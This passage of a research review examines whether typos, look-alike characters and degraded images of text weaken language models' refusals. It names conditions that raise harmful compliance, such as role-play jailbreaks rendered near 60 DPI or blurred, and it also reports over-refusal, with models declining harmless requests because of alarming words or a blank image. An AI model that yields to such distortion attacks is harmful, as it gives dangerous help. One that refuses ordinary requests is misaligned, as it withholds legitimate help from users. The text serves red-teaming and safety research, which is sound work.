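| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 83% | 77% | 86% |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 97% | 93% | 82% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points with neighboring-key typos and 5 with swapped letters. The reading experiments suggest that the typos would also be harder for people. The individual results are less regular, with swapped letters hurting math most and neighboring-key typos hurting it least. The study concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption, because GPT-5.4 did worse with typos when it reasoned at length first, losing 14.7 points on average. But with 400 questions in each mode, the difference of about 5 points could be chance.

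A strong model can also understand nearly all of a message but miss the one character that matters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) replaced characters in 164 textbook questions with look-alikes. In most of the experiments, a single replacement made popular models answer wrongly. In one question, a version of a well-known puzzle about measuring water with jugs, the researchers replaced a 6 with a look-alike symbol. They attribute the resulting error to the textbook version of the puzzle, which has an 8-gallon jug. The researchers tried several replacements for each question until one worked, so the results show that such replacements exist, but not how often a random one would mislead a model. They also found that replacing four 7s in a question could be less effective than replacing one. An evaluator who checks only whether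 a model understands the gist of a message would miss these errors.

### What one typo does inside a model

A model's internal representations can change greatly even when its answers stay correct. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured the angle between a token's internal representation with and without a single typo in it. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 100 harmless prompts. In each prompt they replaced one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, choosing only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged.

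The typo rotated the representation at that token by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, and hardly changed its length. For comparison, the end-of-message representations of two different prompts in the Llama model were 34.6° apart on average. The typo didn't change the number of tokens, so the rotation came from replacing one token with another, not from splitting a word into more tokens.

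The effect of a typo fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens after it. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the representation at the end by only 4.7°, while changing a final question mark to a slash rotated it by 26.4°. Two typos about two tokens apart had a combined effect about 1.6 times that of one alone.

The model can still understand a message when the representation rotates by a large angle. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama replied that the user probably meant France and answered Paris, although the representation at the end of the message had rotated by 44°. David and colleagues also found that classifiers that use these activations to detect malicious prompts were less accurate when messages contained typos.

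To test whether responses changed, the researchers gave each model 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts in three versions: plain, with three or four small errors near the end, and with a neighboring-key typo in every second word. A heavily altered prompt began "Can yoi help ke write w Python funftion". Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the response to each altered version with the response to the plain one. It rated the models as having interpreted the intent the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but rated the responses as equivalent in only 76.6%.

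Of these pairs, 294 came from harmful prompts. In 27 of them (9.2%), the model refused one version and complied with the other. Twelve changed from compliance to refusal and 15 from refusal to compliance. If both directions were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 70% of the time, so the study gives no evidence that typos make these models less safe overall. Random variation between runs probably didn't cause many of the 27 changes, because the models always chose the most likely next token.

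The changes toward compliance occurred mainly when every second word had a typo. David and colleagues report rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen in this condition. These rates correspond to about 22 changed responses, but only 15 responses changed toward compliance, so the rates probably include changes in both directions. If so, only about five of the 27 changes came from the lighter errors.

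Heavy typos changed responses in general, not just refusals. With every second word altered, the responses to about 64% of harmless prompts and 67% of harmful ones remained equivalent. Some of the 15 responses may also have given little help. In the only example David and colleagues print, the model still declined the request, then added general information about a building's security.

### Which changes meet all three conditions

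Look-alike letters come closest to meeting all three conditions. People usually cannot see the difference, and small models can usually read them. They also produced the most new failures in Maddula's study (4.0%), though chance could explain many of these. Adding a few invisible characters caused fewer new failures, and adding one after every letter would probably cause comprehension failures instead.

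Added emoji are easy for both people and models to read, but they clearly increased harmful compliance only in Mistral 7B. Small models often misread leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. This accidentally protects them from harmful requests written that way, but the protection may disappear in more capable models that can read leetspeak. Both people and models can read words with jumbled inner letters, but the experiments described above tested these only in harmless text, so their effect on refusals is unknown.

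The typos that affect refusals most are also the hardest to read. A few slips barely slow a reader, and they rarely changed a refusal in *Latent Undertow*. A wrong key in every second word changed more refusals, but this is also the kind of replacement that slowed readers most and reduced their comprehension. David and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people could still read these messages. Until someone tests this, the 15 changes toward compliance are only candidate examples of a human-readable distortion weakening a refusal. They make up 5.1% of the harmful pairs, which is a reasonable upper estimate of the effect of typos on these three models.

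The closest measurements for the largest models concern moderation, in which a model judges whether someone else's text is acceptable. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested this with Chinese text whose characters had been split into their component parts. GPT-5.5 judged 67.8% of the original texts correctly and between 52.2% and 61.8% of the altered ones across three test settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 55.4% to between 40.1% and 51.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 68.2% to 67.5% in all three settings.

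In these tests, altered characters still affected some large commercial models but barely affected others. The results do not show whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to read the text or read it and misjudged it. They also do not directly measure harmful compliance, since a model can misjudge a text when moderating it and still refuse to act on it. The few-percent rates from small open models therefore can't be assumed to hold for the largest models, where the size of the effect on refusals is still unknown.

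## Degraded text in images

A tokenizer passes on every character of a misspelled word, but a model given a picture of text receives no characters, and letters can be lost before the language model processes the request. Two studies from spring 2026 measured how harmful compliance changes as text in a picture becomes harder to read. One found that harmful compliance was highest when the text was partly degraded, while the other found that degrading the text reduced it.

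### How a model reads writing in a picture

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the three parts of a vision-language model. A vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns them into vectors. A projector converts the vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model writes its answer from these and any typed text. In Anthropic's current models, a patch measures 28 × 28 pixels. With 12-pixel type, it covers four or five letters on each of two lines, so a patch doesn't correspond to a single letter or word.

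The service may also shrink a large picture before the model sees it. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven recent models on random five-character codes printed at ten sizes. On a canvas 1,024 pixels wide, every model read at least half the codes once capital letters were 6 pixels tall, and most needed only a little over 4. On a canvas 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 12 pixels instead of 4.2, mainly because the service had shrunk the picture. Older models need larger letters. Tang and Shin found that GPT-4.1 read at least 90% of characters at letter heights down to 6.0 pixels, and GPT-4o down to 7.2.

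Each type of distortion removes something different:

- Low resolution leaves fewer pixels for each letter, so thin strokes and small gaps merge.
- Blur keeps the number of pixels but fades fine detail. A standard (Gaussian) blur of width σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern with f light-dark cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so the finest patterns fade first.
- Noise adds random variation in brightness, which hides faint strokes more than bold ones.
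- Rotation removes almost no detail, but it turns letters and lines of text in directions that are rare in ordinary documents.
- Occlusion covers some strokes or letters completely, so the reader has to work them out from the rest.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 systems on degraded pictures of text and found that those with higher accuracy on clean pictures were not necessarily more robust. When a model fails to read the text, its reply can also resemble a safe one. In Tang and Shin's tests on household objects filmed from a distance, GPT-5 returned nothing for up to 14.5% of frames with text 20 pixels tall or smaller.

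### A peak at middling resolution

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, put 770 harmful requests inside a role-play story meant to weaken refusals. They rendered each resulting prompt as an image in 9-point Helvetica at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI). Type of that size is 1/8 of an inch high, so at D DPI it is D/8 pixels high. Ten models responded to each image and, when prompted separately, transcribed it. For three of the models, the table shows the share of characters read correctly and the share of requests that drew harmful compliance.

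| Resolution | Type size | Claude Sonnet 4.5: read | Harmful | GPT-4.1: read | Harmful | GLM-4.5V: read | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DPI | 2 px | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 30 DPI | 4 px | 53.6% | 0.3% | 69.3% | 31.8% | 52.0% | 0% |
| 45 DPI | 6 px | 92.3% | 30.1% | 79.6% | 31.7% | 87.5% | 15.8% |
| 60 DPI | 8 px | 92.0% | 42.9% | 84.9% | 32.5% | 95.0% | 43.3% |
| 90 DPI | 11 px | 94.5% | 36.1% | 92.2% | 12.7% | 97.2% | 66.7% |
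| 120 DPI | 15 px | 97.1% | 11.4% | 95.6% | 12.1% | 98.3% | 66.2% |
| 150 DPI | 19 px | 99.3% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 4.9% | 99.0% | 65.8% |
| 300 DPI | 38 px | 99.4% | 0% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 99.7% | 58.3% |
| Plain text | – | – | 0% | – | 12.7% | – | 29.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never complied with the plain-text requests, but it complied with 42.9% of requests shown as images at 60 DPI. With 770 requests, chance could shift that figure by only three or four percentage points. Seven of the ten models show a similar peak followed by a large fall. The other three fit this pattern less well. GLM-4.5V's compliance rate rose and then stayed high. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with between 42% and 58% of requests at every resolution from 45 DPI upward, compared with 47.5% in plain text, and Intern-S1 complied with most requests in any form it could read.

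Lowering the resolution also shrinks the picture, so Song and colleagues added blank margins to low-resolution pictures until they were as large as the clear ones. Harmful compliance changed little, from 47.1% to 42.1% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 and from 67.4% to 69.4% for Qwen3-VL, so the size of the picture does not explain the peak.

The role-play story accounts for much of the peak's height. Without it, harmful compliance at the peak resolution was 9.2% for Doubao and 11.7% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 3.5% and 3.1% for clear pictures and zero for plain text. These increases are too large to be chance, but they are a small fraction of the headline figures.

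The scoring may also have inflated the rates. Three language models judged the replies, and people settled the 4.1% of cases in which the judges disagreed. The judges were told to count a reply as unsafe if it merely agreed to help with something obviously harmful, and their instructions included the reply but not the request. If a tested model misread a key word and gave harmful help with something else, the judges would still have counted the reply as compliance with the original request.

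### Blur and other distortions

Song and colleagues also distorted clear pictures in six ways and gave harmful compliance rates for two models:

| Distortion | Doubao | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Blur | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Covered patches | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| Large square pixels | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Warping | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Added lines and grids | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Noise | 9.5% | 12.9% |

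Blur had by far the largest effect, but there are no transcription rates for the distortions, so blur may have been applied at a strength that suited the effect while the others were too weak or too strong. The 8.1% baseline is also puzzling, because Qwen3-VL complied with 35.1% of clear role-play requests in the resolution experiment. Measured against 35.1%, blur less than doubled the rate, and the other five distortions lowered it. The claim that all kinds of degradation weaken safety therefore depends on which baseline is right.

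### A rise that levels off

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, sent 1,000 harmful requests to four models, both as plain text and as black type on a white 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image. They used twelve type sizes and distorted the 20-pixel version in nine ways. The table shows harmful compliance in some of these conditions.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
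|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 px | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 px | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| 20 px, turned 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| 20 px, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Plain text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Compliance rose until the type was about 10 pixels high and then leveled off. GPT-4o should start to read well at roughly this size, because capital letters are about 70% as tall as the type size, so 7.2-pixel capitals correspond to 10-pixel type. Noise and moderate blur had little effect. Heavy blur reduced compliance in all four models, the opposite of what Song and colleagues found for Doubao and Qwen3-VL. A 90° turn halved Claude's compliance rate, which was 18.0% for unrotated pictures in that experiment, although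 the study describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

Small differences between type sizes mean little, because Qwen3-VL complied with 48.2% of requests in one experiment with undistorted 20-pixel type and 43.4% in another. Claude's compliance was highest at 10 pixels, where it reached 21.6%, about four points above its average for larger type. This could be a weaker version of the peak that Song and colleagues found, or it could be mostly variation between runs.

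The study has no transcription test, so it cannot separate requests that a model misread from those it read and refused. A follow-up by two of the researchers, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, comes closer to separating them. They chose 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude had both helped with in plain text but not in a degraded picture. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o could not read most of them. When the researchers made the text more readable to the model, it refused most of the requests and gave harmful help with only one. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o handled the same words more cautiously in a picture than in plain text.

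Results for the other models were less reassuring. Claude's empty replies to heavily blurred pictures fell from 39 of 50 to 14, and its harmful compliance rose from zero to 28%. Mistral's compliance at 6 pixels rose from 44% to 58%. Part of Claude's increase may be a selection effect, since the researchers picked requests that had just failed, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

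### Plain text compared with image text

The two studies' results for clear text in images agree more closely than their headline findings suggest. Harmful compliance was 35.6% in plain text and at most 7.7% in pictures for GPT-4o, and 46.6% and at most 21.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Song and colleagues' clearest pictures also drew less harmful compliance than plain text from GPT-4.1 (2.1% against 12.7%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0% against 8.0%) and Doubao (4.7% against 17.3%). But clear pictures drew twice as much harmful compliance as plain text from GLM-4.5V, and about 10 percentage points more from two of the three Qwen models.

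Part of the gap in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study comes from the type of request. All 1,000 requests had already been built to weaken refusals, by four different methods:

| Type of request | Number | GPT-4o: plain text | GPT-4o: picture | Claude: plain text | Claude: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made jailbreak prompts | 582 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 42.8% | 21.0% |
| Added character strings, found by automated search | 229 | 76.4% | 4.9% | 59.4% | 11.4% |
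| Requests refined by another language model | 125 | 71.2% | 38.4% | 51.2% | 19.2% |
| Automatically varied templates | 62 | 50.0% | 0% | 24.2% | 12.9% |

The character strings make up 23% of the requests but account for about 58% of GPT-4o's gap between plain text and pictures. An automated search selects these strings for the effect their tokens have on a model. When the string is in a picture, the model receives image patches instead of those tokens, so the string may lose its effect even though the model can read the request. That would make plain text look riskier for a reason unrelated to how safely models treat pictures in general. The strings account for less of Claude's gap, about 39%, because the ready-made prompts also worked half as often in pictures as in plain text.

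The gap is much smaller without such devices. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, sent 472 direct harmful requests to ten open models. The models refused 79% to 99.6% of the requests in plain text, and 62% to 100% when the request was in a picture and the typed text was neutral. Eight of the ten refused less often with the picture, but the average difference was only about 5 percentage points. The typed instruction also differed between the two conditions, so the picture may not account for the whole gap.

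Attaching a picture can change a model's behavior. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, added a blank white image to plain-text requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions rose from 12% to 63%, and its harmful compliance on a matching set fell from 18% to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, while Pixtral 12B's harmful compliance rose from 48% to 81%. A comparison of plain text with image text therefore needs a third condition, plain text with a blank image attached, which neither Song and colleagues nor Balakrishnan and colleagues included.

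*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models were far less likely to reason step by step when a question was given as an image rather than as text. If a model normally recognizes a harmful purpose while reasoning, it could be more likely to miss one in an image, even when it transcribes the text perfectly.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their type sizes overlap, so the disagreement can be seen in a single model.

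| Type size | Song and colleagues | Balakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 px | 30.1% | 1.2% |
| About 8 px | 42.9% | 10.5% |
| 11–12 px | 36.1% | 18.8% |
| 15–16 px | 11.4% | 17.4% |
| 18–19 px | 0.1% | 17.8% |
| Plain text | 0% | 46.6% |

The rates differ most in plain text. Song and colleagues' role-play story never worked on Claude in plain text or in clear pictures, so degradation could only raise the rate. Balakrishnan and colleagues' requests worked nearly half the time in plain text, so the rate could fall a long way. Their judge was also lenient, counting any information that someone with bad intentions might find useful, even with warnings attached. They had turned off the provider's guardrails for the three commercial models, whereas Song and colleagues used the companies' official services. A filter that caught the story in clear text but missed it in degraded text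 would produce the same peak as a change in the model itself.

The way the studies summarize their results widens the apparent difference. Song and colleagues' main table reports each model at the resolution where its harmful compliance was highest, which ranges from 45 to 150 DPI. The table therefore shows the worst case, in which someone picks the resolution to suit the model, rather than the result for a typical low-quality picture. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, complied with 40.8% of requests at 60 DPI but 3.4% at 90 DPI. Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared plain text with the worst type size, but the choice among readable sizes hardly mattered for their models.

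Layout probably contributed as well. Song and colleagues cropped each picture closely around the text, while Balakrishnan and colleagues placed it on a canvas of fixed size. Claude transcribed 92% of the characters in the cropped pictures at 6 pixels. Its compliance at the same size on the larger canvas was 1.2%, perhaps because it could not read the text there.

The conflicting results for blur are harder to explain by strength alone. Balakrishnan and colleagues' heavy blur had a width of 5 pixels on 20-pixel type, or 25% of the type size. Song and colleagues used widths of 7 to 14 pixels on type about 38 pixels high, or 19% to 37%. These ranges overlap, and shrinking a picture would not change the percentages. But the studies tested blur on mostly different models. Both tested a version of Qwen3-VL, but the two versions differ greatly in size, and larger models may be able to read text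 that is too blurred for smaller ones.

One simple equation separates the two accounts. Let r be the share of requests that a model can read at a given level of degradation, and h the share of those that draw harmful compliance. The overall rate is then

harmful compliance = r × h.

If degradation affects only reading, h stays constant and the overall rate rises with r until it levels off. Mistral's results fit this well. With h at 74%, the model would have to read 20% of requests at 6 pixels and 92% at 8. Claude's results in Song and colleagues' study do not fit, because r cannot exceed 1, so h must have been at least 42.9% at 60 DPI, yet it was close to zero for clear images. Either the model became less safe with text it could read, or many of the replies counted as harmful were responses to a misread request.

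The 92% transcription accuracy does not rule out misreading, because it is an average over all characters, most of which belong to the role-play story. A model could transcribe the story well and miss the few words that show what the request is about. Song and colleagues suggest instead that deciphering the text crowds out the safety check, and they support this with measurements inside the models' layers.

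### Whether people could read the pictures

Neither study asked people to read its pictures. The human experts in Song and colleagues' study judged only the models' replies. As evidence that the peak-risk pictures were legible, the researchers ran a separate text-recognition program, PaddleOCR, on them. It recovered 67.7% of the characters and 65.9% of the words. This shows that the text was not destroyed, but it is weak support for legibility because a person who missed a third of the words would often lose the meaning.

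Vision research gives a rough idea of what people could read. People recognize letters mostly from detail of one to three light-dark cycles per letter, according to *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* (Ohnishi and Oda, 2020), so six dots in each direction should be enough. In *Spatiotemporal Pixelization to Increase the Recognition Score of Characters for Retinal Prostheses*, five people recognized single letters well at 8 × 8 pixels and perfectly at 10 × 10. Lowercase letters are about half as tall as the type size. At 60 DPI, where five of Song and colleagues' ten models peaked, they are only about 4 pixels tall. They reach 6 pixels at 90 DPI and 8 at 120. Shades of gray and familiar words would help readers at any of these resolutions.

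The pictures at 60 DPI may therefore fail the legibility condition, while those at 120 DPI probably meet it. At 120 DPI, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Doubao were no more likely to comply than with plain text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rate rose from 0% with plain text to 11.4%, and Qwen3-VL 32B's rose from 36.7% to 80.9%. GLM-4.5V's rate more than doubled. Some of the effect thus seems to persist at sizes people can read, but it is smaller for Claude and absent for several models.

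It is more doubtful that people can read the blurred pictures. By the formula above, the mildest blur in Song and colleagues' study leaves only about 6% of the original contrast at one cycle per small letter. Balakrishnan and colleagues' heavy blur leaves less than 1%, and their moderate blur about 45%. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision on reading* cites an experiment in which only the strongest of several blur levels slowed normally sighted readers, from about 178 words a minute to 136. But it also cites evidence that reading speed improves as detail up to two cycles per letter becomes visible. The blur in Song and colleagues' study removes almost all detail that fine.

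The dangerous range may shift with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can read half of Vohra and Xu's codes when capitals are 4.2 pixels tall, equivalent to about 47 DPI in Song and colleagues' pictures. If failures peak near the limit of what a model can read, they will peak in better models at sizes too small for people to read. Such failures would still matter for misuse, but the reversed test would not cover them.

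### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would give the same models the same harmful requests in three conditions: stated directly, placed inside Song and colleagues' role-play story, and presented in the forms that Balakrishnan and colleagues used. Each request would have a harmless counterpart with similar wording. About 450 harmful requests per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise in harmful compliance from 5% to 10%.

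Each request would appear in nine forms: plain text, plain text with a blank picture, pictures of the text in five type sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and pictures of the text at two strengths of blur. All pictures would have the same dimensions and come with the same typed instruction. Including the requests' harmless counterparts, this makes 24,300 responses per model. The researchers should run at least one open model on their own computers to be sure that no separate filter affects its results.

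As in a well-designed test of typed text, the model would restate each distorted request in a separate conversation, and the researchers would resample apparent new failures. They would score the restatements by meaning rather than by the share of correct characters. Judges would see the original request alongside the model's main reply, so that harmful help with a misread request counts as a comprehension failure.

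People would read only the harmless counterparts, which have the same layout and similar words. They would type out what they saw, as the readers of DecoyBench did, but each reader would see a given message at only one level of degradation, so they could not learn it from a clearer version. With 50 messages in each of the seven picture conditions and five readers per message, this would require 1,750 transcriptions. A condition would pass if, for example, readers recovered the full meaning of 90% of the messages.

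The deciding comparison uses only requests that the model restated correctly from both a clear picture and a degraded one that people could read. If the model complies with the harmful requests more often when the picture is degraded, Song and colleagues are right that degradation by itself weakens safety behavior. If it complies equally often, degradation mainly affects reading, as Balakrishnan and colleagues' results suggest. If compliance rises only with the role-play story, degradation helps a particular kind of jailbreak without making models less safe in general. The harmless counterparts would show whether the model had become more compliant with everything, and the blank-picture condition would show how much of any difference from plain text comes from attaching a picture.

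## Why safety behavior can fail when comprehension holds

A model may understand a distorted request and still give harmful help for several reasons. Its safety training may not have covered text in that form, or it may recognize the harm too late to act on it. Its refusals may depend partly on alarming words that the distortion disguises. The distortion may also make all of the model's behavior less reliable, including its refusals. These explanations are compatible, and most existing experiments fit more than one.

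### Gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues trace mismatched generalization to a difference in training data. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, includes computer code, many languages and encoded files, while safety training uses a smaller, less varied set of examples.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests encoded in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no clear response to 29 of them. GPT-4, a more capable model, responded clearly to all 32 and gave harmful help with 11, compared with one when the requests were in plain text. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone will not close the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covers. Scale may even widen the gap, because larger models learn to read more forms of text, all of which safety training has to cover.

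The evidence is much weaker for text that people can read. GPT-4 gave harmful help with three of the 32 requests in leetspeak and five with the vowels removed. Claude v1.3 helped with none in leetspeak and two without vowels. Differences this small could be due to chance. Even in Base64, GPT-4 complied with only three requests when the researchers did not also ask for an encoded reply.

Wei and colleagues distinguished mismatched generalization from competing objectives, which can make safety training fail even in ordinary English. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, GPT-4 gave harmful help with seven of the 32 requests when told to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement, because a refusal seldom follows such an opening in normal writing. It helped with two when told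 to begin with a neutral greeting instead. Wei and colleagues think a larger model would have the same problem, because the conflict comes from what developers reward in training.

The role-play story in Song and colleagues' pictures probably works through competing objectives, while low resolution changes the form of the input. Their highest rates of harmful compliance required both. This fits the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that combined methods work best. Their strongest combination succeeded with 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Because the pictures combine two methods, the headline rates for degraded pictures cannot show how much of the failure comes from a gap in safety training.

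### Tests on other languages and tasks

A cleaner test keeps the request direct and changes only its form. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request of similar structure, into 18 languages and sent them to three open models. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful requests in languages with plentiful training data, but more than 70% on average in languages with less data, and 97% in Zulu. Writing Korean in Latin letters instead of its usual alphabet raised the share that Aya Expanse 8B failed to refuse from 14% to 98%.

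Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern, but the study counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack. A filter removed replies that were very short or in the wrong language, but it did not check whether the model had understood the request. Under a similar rule, Nguyen and colleagues' translated requests seemed to succeed almost every time, although very few got real help. Many of the apparent safety failures in Zulu may therefore be failures to understand the request. The same may be true of Korean in Latin letters. Ifebi and colleagues found that changing the script weakened the signs of harm in the models' activations, as would happen if the models could not read the text.

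*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares skill and safety in AI agents by training models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe agent. The models copied both about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behavior transferred to new tasks considerably less well than the unsafe behavior. The same thing happened with a program learning to fly a small drone, so the difficulty is not limited to language models.

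*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports better transfer. Safety training reduced profitable rule violations even when the researchers changed the names, documents and tools in a task, or restated the agent's permissions in equivalent words. The two results are compatible if safe behavior carries over to new wording more easily than to a new task. If so, a distorted request should be one of the easier cases, because it is the same task in a new form. However, neither study altered spelling or image quality, and unusual tokens may be a bigger change for a model than unusual words.

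### Recognizing harm too late

Song and colleagues looked for the cause of their compliance peak inside a model's layers. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Their data were 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, of which they used four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. For each layer, a probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the layer's vector for the last token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe labels the input harmful if p is above 0.5.

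The researchers then applied the same probes to pictures of text, without training them on any pictures. With clear pictures, the probes detected harm in the early layers. At the resolutions where harmful compliance peaked, the probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones only in deeper layers.

Song and colleagues attribute the delay to "cognitive overload", proposing that deciphering unclear letters takes up resources that the model would otherwise use to judge the request. They compare this to hearing a pun, where working out the words can delay understanding what they mean. They also cite research that places refusal mainly in the early layers, so harm that the model recognizes in later layers would be recognized too late to trigger a refusal.

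The experiment shows only that late detection and high compliance occurred together. To show that late detection causes compliance, researchers would have to make recognition happen earlier without changing the picture and see whether refusals return. Even then, the result would not show that a limited resource had run out, because a model has to process the text of a request before it can assess it, and unclear letters may take more layers to process, as jumbled words do.

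In the control, blank margins increased the number of tokens about tenfold but hardly changed compliance. This rules out a shortage of tokens and makes it less clear what would be overloaded. Attention might still be limited in some other way, but the researchers did not measure any resource being used up. They could test overload more directly by giving a model a clear harmful request together with a difficult, unrelated task. If overload is the cause, harmful compliance should rise with the difficulty of the second task.

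The probes may also have measured something other than recognition. Song and colleagues at one point describe h as coming from the last token of the model's response. If so, a probe could detect whether the model refused, which happened more often with clear pictures. A probe trained on clean text may also be less reliable on activations from degraded input, since David and colleagues found that even ordinary typos made such classifiers less accurate.

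The researchers rejected the idea that degraded pictures were too unfamiliar for the model. On a two-dimensional map of the model's activations, pictures at the dangerous resolutions mixed with clear ones, while illegible pictures formed separate groups. This suggests that the model processed the degraded pictures as text, but it does not show whether safety training had covered similar pictures, so mismatched generalization remains possible.

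When safety behavior fails, recognition may come late or never become clear. In the languages with the least training data, Ifebi and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were poorly separated in the middle layers and remained so to the end. Those models showed no late recovery like the one the probes detected with degraded pictures.

### Alarming words and other cues

A model may refuse a request partly because it contains words such as "bomb" or "kill", without fully weighing what the person wants. If a distortion disguised those words, the model might no longer refuse, even though it still understood the request.

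Needless refusals show that models react to alarming words. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on harmful and harmless requests, with and without alarming words, using 120 of each kind. The model refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and 8% of the other harmless requests. These two groups came from different collections, so other differences may account for part of the gap.

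The same model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, so it didn't need the words to refuse. But because no higher refusal rate was possible, the test could not show whether the words made refusal more likely. A second model, SmolLM2, refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. With groups of this size, chance could easily explain the difference.

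*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) added one alarming but unrelated word to each of 130 harmful prompts. Eight models had answered all of the original prompts, which left more room for refusals to rise. They rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a larger experiment with Qwen3.5 4B, refusals rose even when the model could identify the out-of-place word in a separate conversation.

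The researchers also tested harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. Replacing one alarming word with a milder synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a different word changed them by at most 2 points. Alarming words seem to matter most when the decision is already close, which would explain why they made little difference to the plainly harmful requests in Kwon's test.

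A blank image can also act as a cue. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang and colleagues found that adding one raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects by 23 to 51 points in three of four commercial models. Refusals of neutral requests rose by no more than 2 points in three of the four. The image's color and size also affected refusals. In Qwen3-VL 8B, a blank image raised refusals from 54% to 86%, while filler text of similar length, about 2,300 tokens, left them at 54%, so longer input does not explain the increase in that model.

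Skewed training data can teach a model to rely on cues like these. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied classifiers that check other models' replies for harm. One training set they examined contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". The researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies, leaving the harmful content in place. At least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of a classifier trained on this data from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the replies. Three neutral sentences had this effect on only 0.7%.

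Two classifiers trained on more varied safe replies changed their verdicts about 5% of the time. Within each family of classifiers, the smaller versions were generally easier to mislead. If the same is true of chat models, larger ones should rely less on surface cues, whereas Wei and colleagues expected larger models to have more gaps in their safety training.

The evidence so far doesn't show that distorting an alarming word stops a model from reacting to it. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang and colleagues found that activations at the alarming word barely predicted refusal. The change that predicted refusal appeared at the end of the prompt and came mainly from the model's late layers. This suggests that the model reacts to a word after recognizing it, so a model that reads "b0mb" as "bomb" might react just as strongly.

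Unusual spelling can even become a cue for refusal, as look-alike characters did for Qwen2.5 7B in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

### A direction for refusal

Words, images and harmful intentions can all affect the same decision because many refusals share an internal signal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found this signal in 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

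r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless).

The result is a vector, r, that points from a typical harmless request toward a typical harmful one. Removing the part of every activation that lay along r stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. One model, when asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous.

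In a simplified picture, the model refuses when

r̂ · x > τ,

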